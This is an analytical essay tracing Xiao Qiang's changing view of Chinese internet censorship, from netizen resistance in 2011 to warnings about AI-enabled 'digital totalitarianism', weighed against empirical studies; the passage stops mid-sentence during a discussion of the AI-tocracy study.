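# How Xiao Qiang's view of the Chinese internet changed, from online resistance to AI-powered state control

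## What Xiao Qiang argued in 2011: internet users were wearing down Party control

Xiao Qiang is a Chinese human rights activist and a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who has studied censorship on the Chinese internet for more than two decades. He founded China Digital Times (CDT), a bilingual website that collects censored Chinese posts and leaked censorship orders. In 2011 he argued that ordinary internet users were slowly wearing down the Chinese Communist Party's control over what people could know and say. By 2019 he was warning that big data and artificial intelligence could make China a "digital totalitarian state". The change in his view was gradual and incomplete, and he still writes about resistance.

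Xiao trained as a physicist, studying at the University of Science and Technology of China before entering the astrophysics doctoral programme at the University of Notre Dame in 1986. After the Tiananmen massacre of 1989 he became a full-time activist, according to a biography from the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). From 1991 to 2002 he ran Human Rights in China, a New York organisation that kept track of political prisoners. It also publicised abuses such as Custody and Repatriation, a system of detention without due process, according to the MacArthur Foundation's fellow profile, *Xiao Qiang* (2001). He joined Berkeley in 2003 and launched CDT that autumn to find out how far new technology could help gather, explain and translate what people in China were writing online. In his own arguments, he later cited CDT for the text of censorship orders that the authorities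 never meant to publish.

### How the censorship worked

The best-known part of the system was the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites and services inside mainland China. Filters at the nine gateways connecting China to the rest of the world blocked tens of thousands of foreign sites. But most of what Chinese users read was on servers inside the country, so the Great Firewall did not affect it.

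The government made companies do most of the censoring. In *Recent Mechanisms of State Control over the Chinese Internet*, testimony to the USCC, Xiao (2007) says the authorities' main strategy is to hold service providers responsible for whatever their customers post, which gives providers good reason to censor them in advance. Guangdong province required every section of an online forum to have a named operator who answered for its content. Sina, one of the largest portals, had staff reading blog posts at all hours. The censors seldom specified everything they wanted removed, so website operators drew up their own lists of banned words from guesswork and informal talks with officials. Xiao's research group at Berkeley obtained a list of more than a thousand words that Chinese forums blocked automatically, including the words for dictatorship, truth and riot police.

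Orders on particular stories came from two offices, both with local counterparts. The Central Propaganda Department, a Party organ so secretive that it had no website, kept media content in line with Party policy. The State Council Information Office supervised every site that carried news. A senior manager at one of the biggest portals told Xiao in an anonymous interview that the portal received instructions at least three times a day. The Ministry of Public Security also had internet police from 2000, and users who went too far could go to prison, often for "subversion".

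All this changed people's behaviour. In 2005 eight universities made students register under their real names on campus forums. Wuhan University's forum, which used to have up to 10,000 people online at peak times, dropped to about 1,000.

### Why he was already hopeful

Xiao was not optimistic at first. In *The Great Firewall of China*, a 2002 opinion piece, he and Beach counted more than 60 internet laws since 1995 and more than 30,000 state security employees watching websites, chat rooms and private e-mail. They wrote that new rules forcing web publishers to censor themselves were "destroying the buds of free expression". But they also saw a protest movement forming around a declaration of internet users' rights that more than 600 people had backed.

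A death in police custody seems to have changed his tone. In March 2003 police in Guangzhou stopped Sun Zhigang, a 27-year-old graduate without the right identity papers, and he died three days later. The authorities refused to investigate. His parents posted the facts online, a reporter at a local newspaper took up the story, and when it reached Sina, readers left 4,000 comments within two hours. State television then covered it too. Four professors petitioned the national legislature in May, and three months later the government abolished the Custody and Repatriation system. Xiao's old organisation had spent years publicising that system, so the speed of the change understandably impressed him. His 2004 essay for Nieman Reports, *The Rising Tide of Internet Opinion in China*, ends by describing China as on "an irreversible course toward greater openness". The same essay reports, as one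 episode in a longer story, that three editors at the newspaper were by then in prison, apparently in retaliation.

He held to this view when the government pushed back. In September 2005 it issued new rules for online news, the first significant revision since 2000 according to the OpenNet Initiative's *Bulletin 012*. Xiao responded with a commentary in the *Asian Wall Street Journal*, which argued that the censors faced a losing battle, according to Mudie's *China*, a notice on the citizen-media site Global Voices. He was more guarded in a radio interview about the rules, On the Media's *Restricted Neighborhood*, where he said that users bypassed the censors but that the rules would still have a chilling effect. He also pointed out that the two new prohibitions barred people from using the internet to promote illegal organisations or call illegal demonstrations. The government had seen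 anti-Japanese protests spring up across the country that spring, and it was more afraid of people using the internet to organise than to get information.

By 2007, Xiao was telling the USCC that the Party had so far been "quite effective" at containing the internet's political impact, and that the erosion of its ideological and social control was "underway". In his 2011 article, he tried to explain how both could be true.

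### Block, expose, spread like fire

Xiao's *Liberation Technology: The Battle for the Chinese Internet* appeared in the April 2011 issue of the *Journal of Democracy*. According to its abstract, online activism "gradually undermines the values and ideology that reproduce compliance" with Party rule. A Portuguese translation followed in MacKinnon, Xiao and colleagues' *Journal of Democracy em Português* (2012).

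Xiao reports that China had 384 million internet users at the end of 2009, 53 million of whom had come online in the previous six months. The country had 145 million active bloggers, and forum users published two million posts a day. Earlier media let a few people broadcast to many, but online anyone could post, and posts could spread by many routes. Pressuring a single editor or website was therefore no longer enough to stop a post from spreading.

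He then sums up the contest between the authorities and netizens (internet users who take part in public discussion) in three Chinese characters. *Feng* means to block, and covers everything the censors do. *Shai* means to put something out in the sun. Netizens first used it for posting their salaries for comparison, or their holiday photographs, and later for posting what they knew about corrupt officials and the rich. *Huo* means fire, and describes how a story spreads faster than anyone can delete it as thousands of people comment on it and copy it.

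Xiao argued that scandals could sometimes spread online despite the state's power because of how censorship was organised. Local officials could order deletions only on servers in their own territory. If a scandal in one province surfaced on a website in another, the officials it embarrassed had no direct way to remove it, and officials elsewhere had no particular reason to help. The central authorities could have ordered a national ban, but they often did not bother when a scandal was purely local. Sometimes they welcomed the exposure, since public anger kept junior officials in check and released frustration that might otherwise have led to street protests.

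Censors also had to wait for orders that came only after an event, and by then a story could have reached millions of people. Newspapers then had an excuse to cover it because the public was already discussing it. It helped that many journalists worked for state-controlled media by day and blogged at night. Once a story had appeared in the official press, netizens could keep discussing it with some protection, and the government found it harder to pretend that nothing had happened.

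### The chemical plant in Xiamen

Xiao's main example is a protest in Xiamen, a port city in Fujian province. In March 2007 a blogger named Lian Yue began warning residents about a factory planned for the city that would make paraxylene (PX), an industrial chemical. He urged them to demonstrate against it. City and provincial officials deleted posts against the factory from the servers they controlled. Lian's blog stayed up because its server was in another province.

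From there the warning spread through e-mail, instant messages and text messages. A few months later several thousand people ignored official warnings and gathered outside the city government's offices. They posted photographs and text to their blogs directly from their phones so that others could follow the protest as it happened. Six months later, after two public hearings, the city decided to move the project. Xinhua, the state news agency, praised the reversal as a sign that the views of ordinary people now carried more weight.

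This case contains every part of Xiao's mechanism, including the server across the provincial border. Conditions also favoured the protesters, since their demand concerned one factory, the losers were local officials, and the central government seems to have given up very little. The China Story's *Discontent in Digital China* traces the expression "collective stroll" to this protest; the phrase helped later organisers avoid censored words such as "demonstration". Such strolls usually took place in wealthy coastal cities and opposed building projects, and they rarely concerned human rights or the Party's right to rule.

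A case from 2010 shows the timing more clearly. A drunk 22-year-old driver hit two students at Hebei University, killing one, and shouted at the people who stopped him that his father was Li Gang. Li Gang was deputy head of the local public security department. Four days later, the forum Mop.com invited users to work the line "My father is Li Gang" into classical Chinese poems, and received more than 6,000 entries. The Central Propaganda Department's order to stop reached websites a few days after that, but the line had already become a lasting national joke about privilege.

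Internet users also used jokes to get past keyword filters. The grass-mud horse, an imaginary animal from an online video of early 2009, has a name that sounds almost exactly like a Chinese obscenity. Within weeks it had become the mascot of people who were fed up with censorship. Its enemy was the river crab, *hexie*, which sounds like the word for "harmony". The government of the time justified censorship as part of building a "harmonious society", so netizens said that a deleted post had been "harmonised". ChinaFile's *China at the Tipping Point?* explains that the crab is also a bully in Chinese folklore, which added to the insult.

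### What he concluded, and where he saw the limits

In the 2011 article, Xiao concluded from cases like these that independent voices online, together with the more liberal newspapers, were slowly wearing away the Party's social and ideological control. He wrote that the government was learning to compromise and negotiate in response. In a BBC interview reposted on China Digital Times, he called the Chinese internet "really a contested space", but the article goes further and also describes it as a catalyst for social and political change. He argued that citizens were learning online to take part in public affairs, and that a generation that could set the public agenda had grown up with the internet.

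The last point has better evidence than one might expect. In 2007 a research director at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, published a list of five examples of progress in China's political system. Four were official reactions to events that had started online. The evidence that people's values were changing is weaker. Xiao relies on a study by Xinhua's website of the most popular topics on three large forums in 2007, which found that netizens often used phrases such as "the right to know" and "the right to monitor the government". This suggests a change in values, but the study covered people who already liked to argue about politics, and it left out every topic that the censors had deleted.

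Xiao acknowledged that censors could achieve almost total control of a subject when officials made it a priority. He gave the example of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned writer who won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2010. The Central Propaganda Department told all websites to post nothing about the prize and to delete anything already posted. The State Council Information Office extended the ban to forums, blogs and microblogs. Afterwards it was hard to find any mention of the prize on the Chinese internet, let alone Liu's name or writings. The censorship had none of its usual gaps because the order was national and immediate.

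Xiao also describes an outcome between those of Xiamen and the Nobel Prize, in which the leadership acknowledged a scandal but took control of how it was reported. In 2007 netizens exposed slave labour at brick kilns in Shanxi province, where owners had colluded with local police and Party officials and some of the workers were kidnapped children. China's president and premier both expressed concern in public. Meanwhile, the State Council Information Office was instructing news portals to stress how well the government was responding and to delete anything damaging.

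### MacKinnon's darker reading

The same issue of the *Journal of Democracy* carried an article by Rebecca MacKinnon, a co-founder of Global Voices, who argued that the regime had adapted to the internet. She had set out the idea six months earlier in *Networked Authoritarianism in China and Beyond* (MacKinnon 2010), which uses the term "networked authoritarianism" for a system in which one party stays in control while people argue freely online about many of the country's problems. The government follows the arguments and sometimes gives way. People therefore have "a much greater sense of freedom" than under older dictatorships, but they have no guaranteed rights, the courts serve the ruling party, and anyone the leaders consider a threat can still go to jail.

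MacKinnon takes her main distinction, between "voice" and "exit", from the political scientist Yongnian Zheng. Voice means asking the government to behave better, for instance by moving a factory or punishing a corrupt official. Exit means calling for an end to one-party rule or for a region's independence. Online voice campaigns often succeed because reform-minded officials can use them against their rivals. Exit campaigns unite all officials against them, and the state crushes them. If that is the pattern, a rising number of successful online campaigns is weak evidence that the Party is losing power. The Party may be getting better information about what annoys people, and gaining legitimacy when it responds.

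Xiao's own cases fit this pattern, which is awkward for his argument. Sun Zhigang, Xiamen, the brick kilns and Li Gang are all examples of voice. Liu Xiaobo, who had challenged one-party rule itself, is an example of exit, and in his case the censors won outright. Xiao acknowledges the safety valve in his article, but he disagreed with MacKinnon about the long run. He thought that people who had won small arguments with the state would come to expect more from it, and that ridicule would weaken the Party's authority even where it changed no policy. The events of 2007 to 2010 could not show whether he was right about these long-term effects.

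The two articles explain the Green Dam reversal differently. In 2009 the government ordered computer makers to install filtering software called Green Dam on every machine sold in China, then withdrew the order. Xiao attributes the withdrawal to a public outcry, while MacKinnon credits the American computer industry and the US government. She adds, as Xiao does not, that within months there were reports of local governments requiring similar products at the level of schools, apartment blocks and internet providers, where neither individual users nor foreign companies had any say.

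She also gave figures for controls that most netizens never saw. Arrests and indictments for "endangering state security", the usual charge against dissidents, more than doubled in 2008, for the second time in three years. Various levels of government paid at least 280,000 people to comment online. After ethnic riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, the authorities cut off the internet throughout the region for six months. MacKinnon concluded that public discussion was growing with the government's encouragement, while the ability to organise serious opposition had shrunk over the previous decade. Her account explains more easily than Xiao's why the Party was still secure after so many local stories had escaped its control, though his better explains how they escaped.

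At a US congressional commission hearing in November 2011, Representative Tim Walz asked Xiao whether social media would be the silver bullet that transformed China, as people had once expected of television and later mobile phones. "I don't think anything is a silver bullet," Xiao replied, according to the hearing record, *China's Censorship of the Internet and Social Media* (2011). He said democracy would take a long time and depend on much besides technology. But he still believed that the government was losing ground, and pointed to the artist Ai Weiwei, who faced a $2.4 million tax bill that Xiao regarded as political persecution. Censors had ordered internet companies to delete any news that Ai was borrowing money from the public to pay it. More than 30,000 people still lent him money, under their real names.

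Walz worried that successes like this would tempt the government to clamp down harder. "It is true," Xiao said. Xi Jinping became Party leader a year later. According to the Hoover Institution, he named the "battle" for public opinion as one of the Party's core objectives at the start of his tenure.

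## 2012 to early 2018: tighter control, and continued hope in resistance

Xi's government began closing the gaps that, in Xiao's 2011 account, had let stories get past the censors. New rules between 2012 and 2017 centralized control of the internet and made spreading a story riskier.

### The new controls

In December 2012, a month after Xi became Party leader, the national legislature ordered internet companies to collect their users' real names. The following September, the country's highest court and chief prosecutors ruled that a person could go to prison for up to three years for posting a false "rumour" if other users reposted it more than 500 times. *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* (Xiao, 2019) cites a BBC report from October 2013 in which state media said two million people were monitoring microblogs, services for short public posts, of which Sina Weibo was the best known.

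In his written testimony to the USCC, *Access to Information in the People's Republic of China*, Xiao (2017) describes the measures that followed. In early 2014 the Party set up a leading group for internet policy, chaired by Xi Jinping himself. In November 2016 the legislature passed a cybersecurity law that required companies to watch their networks more closely, submit equipment for security reviews and hand data to investigators on request. On 2 May 2017, two days before Xiao testified, the Cyberspace Administration of China issued rules requiring a government licence for anyone who distributed news online, including through blogs, forums and messaging apps. These rules were the first full update since 2005.

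The government also made it harder to get around the Great Firewall. Xiao's laboratory at Berkeley found that the firewall blocked 1,382 of the world's 10,000 most visited websites. Many people reached the blocked sites through virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a user's traffic through a server abroad. Early in 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began a campaign against unlicensed VPNs. Apple removed hundreds of VPN apps from its Chinese store that summer, and the authorities set March 2018 as the date for blocking every unlicensed service.

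As well as censoring the internet, officials recruited, and often paid, commenters to defend government policy online. These commenters, nicknamed the "Fifty Cent Party", also attacked liberal intellectuals and monitored other users, often under false identities. In 2015 an anonymous Twitter user leaked e-mail archives from several propaganda offices, including the Communist Youth League branch responsible for Shanghai's universities. Xiao concluded from the archives that the League had mobilised more than ten million college students for "public opinion struggle". That would be more than a quarter of all students in Chinese higher education at the time, so the figure may be a recruitment target rather than the number who took part.

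### The May 2017 testimony

Xiao acknowledged to the commission that four years of stricter control had caused "a clear decline in the lively discussion of social causes" on popular microblogs. He still said that "the erosion of the Party's old ideological and social control is underway", almost the same claim he had made to the commission in 2007. He did not name any power the Party had lost, though one would expect an identifiable loss after ten years of erosion.

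His main example of resistance is the surname Zhao. In Lu Xun's novella *The True Story of Ah Q*, Ah Q, a poor villager, claims to be related to the local landlords, the Zhaos. Old Master Zhao slaps him and asks whether he is worthy of the name. Around the end of 2015, netizens began to call the people who hold power in China "the Zhao family" and the country "Zhao country". Like the grass-mud horse, the term was hard to filter, because censors could not easily ban one of China's most common surnames.

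Xiao attached a translation of a netizen's essay from December 2015 that explains the joke. Schools and state media teach people that loving the country means loving the government, but a citizen who asks for a share of what the country owns gets the same answer as Ah Q. The netizen was pleased to report that government supporters who tell critics to leave China have no reply when asked whether their own surname is Zhao.

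Xiao thought such language could do more than mock. As long as "Zhao country" is an insult, officials can answer it with insults of their own. In his view, once people use it without sarcasm, as the ordinary name for their country, they have stopped identifying the nation with the Party. He hoped this would make an eventual change of regime more likely to be peaceful. He had used nearly the same words five years earlier about *guiguo*, "your honourable country", a polite phrase for a foreigner's homeland that netizens had begun to apply to China. The University of California, Berkeley, reported those earlier remarks in *The grass-mud horse, online censorship, and China's national identity* (2012). Netizens had clearly kept inventing new terms under Xi, but it is harder to say whether the terms changed anyone's loyalties, and Xiao offers no measure of this.

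He also told the commission that censorship and propaganda work best when people do not notice them. Once exposed, he argued, deleted posts, blocked websites and fake commenters can speed up the loss of public trust in the government. The Berkeley article gives an example from July 2011, when a high-speed train crashed in Zhejiang province. Someone leaked the orders to cover up the crash, photographs showed bulldozers burying the evidence, and the public anger that followed forced the government to dismiss the railway ministry's spokesman.

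CDT's work depends on the same idea, so Xiao had a stake in the argument. Over five years, CDT had collected more than 2,700 leaked censorship orders, along with 2,500 terms that Weibo had banned from its search results, 157 of them about the Tiananmen massacre. He also said that CDT had made the Fifty Cent Party archive searchable for people outside China, although he hoped to affect the trust of people inside the country.

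Xiao found signs of resistance within the establishment too. Sun Liping, a sociologist with 5.2 million Weibo followers, asked in a published essay whether it was more civilised to transfer power by bloodshed or by election. In June 2016, 78 scientists from the Chinese Academy of Sciences urged Xi to loosen control of the web. In March 2017 Luo Fuhe, a vice-chair of the advisory body that meets alongside the national legislature, publicly proposed faster access to foreign websites. He complained that some university sites took half an hour to load and that some scholars had to go to Hong Kong at weekends to do research.

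Xiao thought it significant that Luo made his proposal public when he could have submitted it quietly. Luo accepted that the state should block hostile political sites, and asked only for an official list of them so that scholars could use the rest. He was a senior figure, and his request was a very mild form of what MacKinnon calls "voice", but propaganda officials still ordered websites to delete all coverage of it. The episode seems to show how little criticism the authorities would now accept at least as much as it shows resistance.

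### "A digital totalitarian state"

Ten months later Xiao used much harsher language in response to an arrest. In February 2018 state television's Lunar New Year gala honoured a 93-year-old engineer from China's first nuclear submarine programme, who had not contacted his family for 30 years in order to protect state secrets. A former lawyer in Shandong province called this "shameless" on Weibo. Police detained him three days later, held him for ten days and fined him about $79, and Sina deleted his account.

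Xiao told this story in an essay for The WorldPost, a partnership between the Berggruen Institute and *The Washington Post*. The essay must have appeared around the end of February 2018, since the gala aired on 15 February and Xiao writes that the March deadline for VPNs is still to come.

Much of the essay comes from the testimony, including the passages on the Fifty Cent Party, the ten million students and the 1,382 blocked websites. Xiao added research by Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto, on surveillance of the messaging app WeChat. This surveillance continued when Chinese students took their phones abroad. He left out the Zhao family and Luo's proposal, and no longer said that the Party's control was eroding. Instead he wrote that "we are witnessing China rise as a digital totalitarian state".

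The phrase came from *The Economist*, which had used it in 2016 to describe the government's plans for social credit. Xiao does not discuss social credit in his essay, and he does not base his argument on artificial intelligence in either the essay or the testimony. As evidence for the word "totalitarian", he cited police detention, deleted accounts, monitored messages and human commenters. Others soon interpreted the phrase more broadly. According to Democracy Digest, an article in *MIT Technology Review* later in 2018 said that Xiao had applied it to China's "data-enhanced governance".

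He still ended with resistance, though less confidently than before. His doubts had shifted from the strength of the state to the public's willingness to resist it. In 2017 he had written as if resistance would one day outgrow compliance, and had asked whether the state's control could survive that. In 2018 he wrote that resistance "may" become the stronger force, and was sure that if it did, repression on social media would be unsustainable.

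China had more than 750 million internet users by the end of 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Internet Freedom in China* (2018), about twice as many as when Xiao was gathering material for his 2011 article. Whether these users threatened the Party's control depended on what they wrote and wanted to read, and researchers had measured both.

### Which posts the censors deleted

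*How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) tested the common belief that censors mainly remove criticism. The researchers' software downloaded posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors reached them, and later checked which had disappeared. It collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics, from Ai Weiwei to an online video game, and the researchers analysed a random sample of 127,283. Overall, censors deleted about 13% of posts, usually within a day.

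The researchers then found 87 sudden surges in discussion and identified the event behind each one. For each surge, they compared the share of posts deleted during it with the share deleted at other times. When the event involved protests, people who had organised protests before, or nationalist anger of a kind that had brought crowds out in the past, the deletion rate was on average 27 percentage points higher than at other times. During surges about government policy or other news, it was slightly lower than usual.

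Whether a post supported or attacked the government made no measurable difference to whether censors deleted it. They removed roughly 80% of posts about Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia and a bombing in Fuzhou, but only about 10% of posts on the one-child policy, corruption policy and food prices. They left up a tirade that accused a named city's officials of greed and of keeping mistresses, but deleted a post that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's record on housing demolition. They also deleted a rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation, apparently because it had set off a rush to the shops.

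These results weaken Xiao's case that online criticism was wearing down control. If officials left most criticism alone because they thought it harmless, the amount of it does not show that they were losing control. It may even have been useful to them, as King and colleagues suggest, which fits MacKinnon's reading better than Xiao's. The results support Xiao's argument about trust more. Apart from pornography, criticism of the censors was the only subject that censors deleted heavily all the time, even when no event had set off a surge. Officials apparently agreed with him that public discussion of censorship could hurt them.

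But the posts dated from before Xi took power, and the study left out microblogs, where Xiao saw both the liveliest debate and its decline. It also could not count posts that people were too frightened to write. A later study, *Dilemma of Criticism*, accepts that the finding about collective action is well supported but says it cannot explain every decision to censor. The finding does not easily explain why the lawyer who insulted the submarine engineer spent ten days in detention, since he was not organising anything.

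### Free access for students in Beijing

Xiao ended his 2017 testimony by asking Congress for much more money for internet freedom, including tools that help people get past the firewall. Chen and Yang (2019) tested the effects of such tools in *The Impact of Media Censorship*. In late 2015 they recruited about 1,800 undergraduates at two Beijing universities and set aside the 331 who already used a circumvention tool. They gave a random two-thirds of the others a fast, reliable one, free for 18 months. Some of these students also received four months of encouragement to read foreign news, first through newsletters and then through quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which students could find on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*.

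Free access alone had very little effect. Only 55% of the students who received just the tool activated it, while 86% of those who won a free video-streaming account activated theirs. Fewer than 5% of the active users regularly read foreign news.

Paying students to look at foreign news had a lasting effect. While the quizzes were running, students who had activated the tool spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the *Times* site, and they kept reading after the payments stopped. When the free subscription ran out, 23% of the encouraged group paid to renew it. Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated how much they could learn from foreign news. "We have to carefully think about the demand for information too," Yang told the American Economic Association.

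The experiment also bears on Xiao's claim that people trust the state less when its censorship is exposed. More than 99% of the students knew about censorship at the outset, but that knowledge had not led them to seek out censored material. Seeing it led the encouraged students to believe that domestic media were more heavily censored than they had thought, and their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower on a ten-point scale than that of students who had not read foreign news.

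The students' behaviour changed less than their opinions. They talked about politics more, but were no more likely to report joining protests or voting in local elections. Many of them wanted to leave China. About 21% of the other students planned to apply to graduate schools abroad, and the share was 13.5 percentage points higher among those who had received both the tool and the encouragement. Uncensored news therefore weakened the Party's influence on these students' beliefs, as Xiao would have predicted, but did not produce the resistance he expected to follow. However, most of the students were from an elite university, and 18 months may be too short for such effects to appear.

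News did not spread far from the students who read it, either. A student whose roommate had learned of a censored event was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. Chen and Yang used these results to simulate what share of students could answer a question about the Panama Papers, the 2016 leak on offshore companies, if every student had free access. The share rose by only 3 percentage points. Adding the encouragement raised it by another 30 points, to 98%. The simulation leaves out any government response, and the researchers thought access for the whole population would probably provoke a crackdown.

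## 2019 to 2023: the argument that data and AI let the state act before opposition forms

Xiao published *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* in January 2019 in the *Journal of Democracy*, where his hopeful article had appeared eight years earlier. He now supported the phrase "digital totalitarian state" with an argument about data, and made artificial intelligence central for the first time.

### Linking people to their actions

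Xiao's argument begins with the state's ability to identify people. He reports that China had 176 million surveillance cameras in 2017 and planned to have 626 million by 2020, with face recognition becoming a standard feature. A programme called Sharp Eyes, launched in 2015, was meant to cover every public space of certain kinds by 2020 and to let officials compare footage from all over the country. The Ministry of Public Security was testing software from iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, that could pick out a particular speaker on the phone. The national DNA database held 54 million records, and official documents suggested a target of 100 million by 2020.

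The police took DNA from people they did not suspect of any crime, including migrant workers and coal miners. In Xinjiang, home of the largely Muslim Uyghur minority, guidelines issued in 2017 required samples from all residents aged 12 to 65. Officials filed the results with each person's household registration. Xiao thought police in the rest of China might soon adopt similar "predictive policing", using data to decide whom to watch.

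The state could then attach a record of behaviour to each identity. Real-name rules connected online accounts to their owners, and people had to show identity cards to post a parcel or board a bus. Alibaba's credit service collected data on its users' friends and shopping habits, and the cybersecurity law gave investigators access to data held by companies. Xiao called the common element the "ability to persistently link people's identities and activities", a phrase he took from an article on CDT.

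The Social Credit System, which the government announced in 2014, was supposed to combine many of these records. By mid-2017, more than 30 government bodies had supplied 400 datasets. By mid-2018, the authorities had reportedly restricted 11 million people from buying airline tickets and 4.25 million from buying high-speed rail tickets. Xiao expected serious consequences for anyone whose political activity attracted official attention.

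Xiao expected AI to combine clues from all these sources and help the state "identify and quash opposition in advance". In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, had published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which described the technology as "irreplaceable" for maintaining social stability. Xiao's argument depends on AI detecting opposition early, but he gives little evidence that it can. His largest figures for cameras and DNA are targets, and he describes no protest that officials prevented by predicting it.

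### Why this would close the gaps of 2011

Censors can delete a post only after it appears, and its author can then write another. Xiao's 2011 argument relied on that delay and on the provincial borders that limited local officials.

A national pool of data would get around both problems. In a case like Xiamen, the police could trace the people who forwarded the blogger Lian Yue's warning by text message, visit them before the day of the protest and stop them from travelling, all without taking down his blog. Many people might also decide not to copy a post if doing so could affect their chances of getting a loan or a train ticket.

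Central officials had sometimes let scandals spread because they wanted local wrongdoing exposed. They could also find out about it in another way, so they would need netizens less.

Xiao ends the article by warning that China is well on its way to becoming the world's first "responsive tyranny", another phrase he credits to *The Economist*, and perhaps even a "digital totalitarian state". He calls this a nightmare for Chinese citizens. His earlier texts had ended with jokes and growing resistance, but he mentions neither here. Still, "perhaps even" is more cautious than the wording of his 2018 essay.

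### How he explained the change

In spring 2019 Xiao lectured at the University of Notre Dame. The abstract for *The Rise of a “Brave New China”* describes two periods. The internet reached China five years after the Tiananmen massacre and helped citizens speak, share information and organise protests. After 2012 Xi cracked down on online speech, while biometrics, big data and AI increased the state's power to monitor people. Xiao wrote in a ChinaFile symposium that year that such technology let the state control a vast population "with ease" and also "micro-target individuals" (quoted in Democracy Digest's *China ‘normalizing and enabling’ global authoritarianism*).

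Xiao explained his change of mind most directly in *Digital tools give repressive governments the upper hand*, a Körber-Stiftung interview apparently from 2021. He said he had once believed that digital innovation was "great news for repressed and censored people", but that "technology has changed". It used to empower ordinary people, he said, but now it helped companies understand their customers and states manipulate their citizens.

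The interviewer also asked how digital control differed from older kinds. Xiao replied that when he was growing up under Mao, the state already controlled every aspect of people's lives. Now, he said, it had or was acquiring access to everyone's health records, financial transactions and phone locations, and big data and AI offered a "more effective and targeted" way to use them. This comes close to saying that AI surpasses older forms of control, though the advantage he claims for it is precision rather than scope.

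His account does not quite fit his own record. He told Körber-Stiftung that he had held the hopeful view "until the early 2000s", but he defended a version of it in 2011 and again before the USCC in 2017. He also presents technology as the main cause, whereas in the 2019 article and lecture Xi's crackdown comes first and technology strengthens it. Politics probably mattered at least as much as technology, because most of the controls he described in 2017 did not depend on AI.

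In the same interview he said that, as an exile, he did "not have the right to be pessimistic". But he said Chinese civil society had almost no power to resist measures such as face recognition, and that many people welcomed them for convenience and safety.

Around this time Xiao began to use a milder term than "totalitarian". In a January interview with the Hoover Institution (2021), he discussed China's "digital authoritarianism", and the same phrase appears in the title of his talk at a May workshop, Stanford FSI's *Digital Activism and Authoritarian Adaptation in the Middle East* (2021). It may have been the usual term among the researchers he was addressing. His 2023 chapter for the journal *Global Policy* does not use the word "totalitarian".

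### Surveillance as an export

Xiao had raised the danger of exports in 2019, and it became a larger part of his message. In an April 2021 interview with Forum 2000, *Digital authoritarianism in China undermines democratic values*, he said that the technology China had built for use at home had made the country an influence on "global authoritarianism". *China's Role in Global Digital Repression* (Xiao, 2023) gives his fullest account of the problem. It cites a 2019 study that found Chinese companies had sold surveillance technology to at least 63 countries. Xiao had told Körber-Stiftung "some hundred", but he was also counting censorship technology. A database from an Australian research institute listed 75 "smart city" or public safety projects involving 12 large Chinese companies.

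He also describes how China trains foreign officials to control public opinion and tries to influence technical standards. Huawei and state-run companies proposed a new internet protocol at a United Nations agency, and Xiao says the protocol would have given governments much more control over online services. But he writes that AI can also be "a force for good".

Leaked files give a better idea of how buyers use the equipment, which the sales figures do not show. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the research group InterSecLab found from such files that China was exporting censorship systems in which AI flags suspicious users or traffic. Human analysts then review the alerts and decide what to do.

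Daniela Stockmann and Ting Luo, political scientists who wrote *Governing Digital China*, doubt that many countries can copy the whole Chinese approach. Stockmann told Hendrix (2026), in *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China*, that it requires a government rich enough to become a paying client of its technology companies. She and Luo had found little evidence of any other country using the model. That counts against the idea that China is exporting its political system, but a government can still buy Chinese cameras and use them against its opponents without copying the rest of the approach.

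### Social credit and the companies

Stockmann and Luo also disagree with a common picture of the Social Credit System, associated with the television series *Black Mirror*, in which everyone carries a personal rating. Kuo's *Transcript* (2026) of an interview with them calls this picture a myth. It divides the system into two parts: a financial and commercial credit infrastructure, and programmes in which local governments reward or punish behaviour. On this description, there is no single national score for each citizen.

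Xiao's 2019 article comes close to repeating the myth. He writes that social credit systems give citizens "a comprehensive score", and attributes the travel restrictions to poor scores. The restrictions could still do real harm, but they require only a blacklist. The commercial part of social credit also had an ordinary purpose. Luo told Hendrix that many Chinese people used cash and had no credit history, so Alibaba's payment records helped lenders decide whom to trust.

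Xiao describes the technology giants as "tightly integrated" with the Party and notes that more than 70% of private enterprises have Party organisations inside them. Stockmann and Luo also question how firmly the state controls the companies that hold people's data, and think the state and the companies depend on each other. Officials do not know how to run a platform, so they ask companies such as Tencent and Sina how to present the Party's achievements online, and the advice shapes what officials do. Users also have some influence. In a national survey, the average internet user preferred less censorship, and many people took steps to protect their privacy. When a platform became too restrictive, some users moved to another, and companies sometimes responded.

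Stockmann and Luo call this arrangement "popular corporatism". They reject two comparisons Xiao had used to describe China, "Big Brother" and "Brave New World". However, they collected their data before the COVID-19 pandemic, and Stockmann says researchers can no longer run such a survey in China. She also thinks an insecure leadership could still move towards the Big Brother model. A company's influence over officials doesn't necessarily protect the officials' critics either, since a company that sells surveillance software earns more when the police want to watch more people.

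### Did police AI prevent unrest?

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether that software works. One of the four economists, David Yang, had also run the experiment with students in Beijing. The team used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They then searched about three million government contracts for purchases from face-recognition companies and found 28,023 by police and other security agencies.

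The study first examined purchases of police AI after unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varied, purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, so the police were mostly reacting to trouble that had already happened.

It was harder to tell whether the purchases prevented further unrest. The places that bought the most AI were often the ones with the most unrest, so a simple comparison could make the technology look useless or even harmful. The economists therefore used the weather. They identified combinations of conditions, such as thunder and poor visibility, that made unrest more or less likely on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. They then tested whether the same weather led to less unrest in prefectures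 that already had more police AI.

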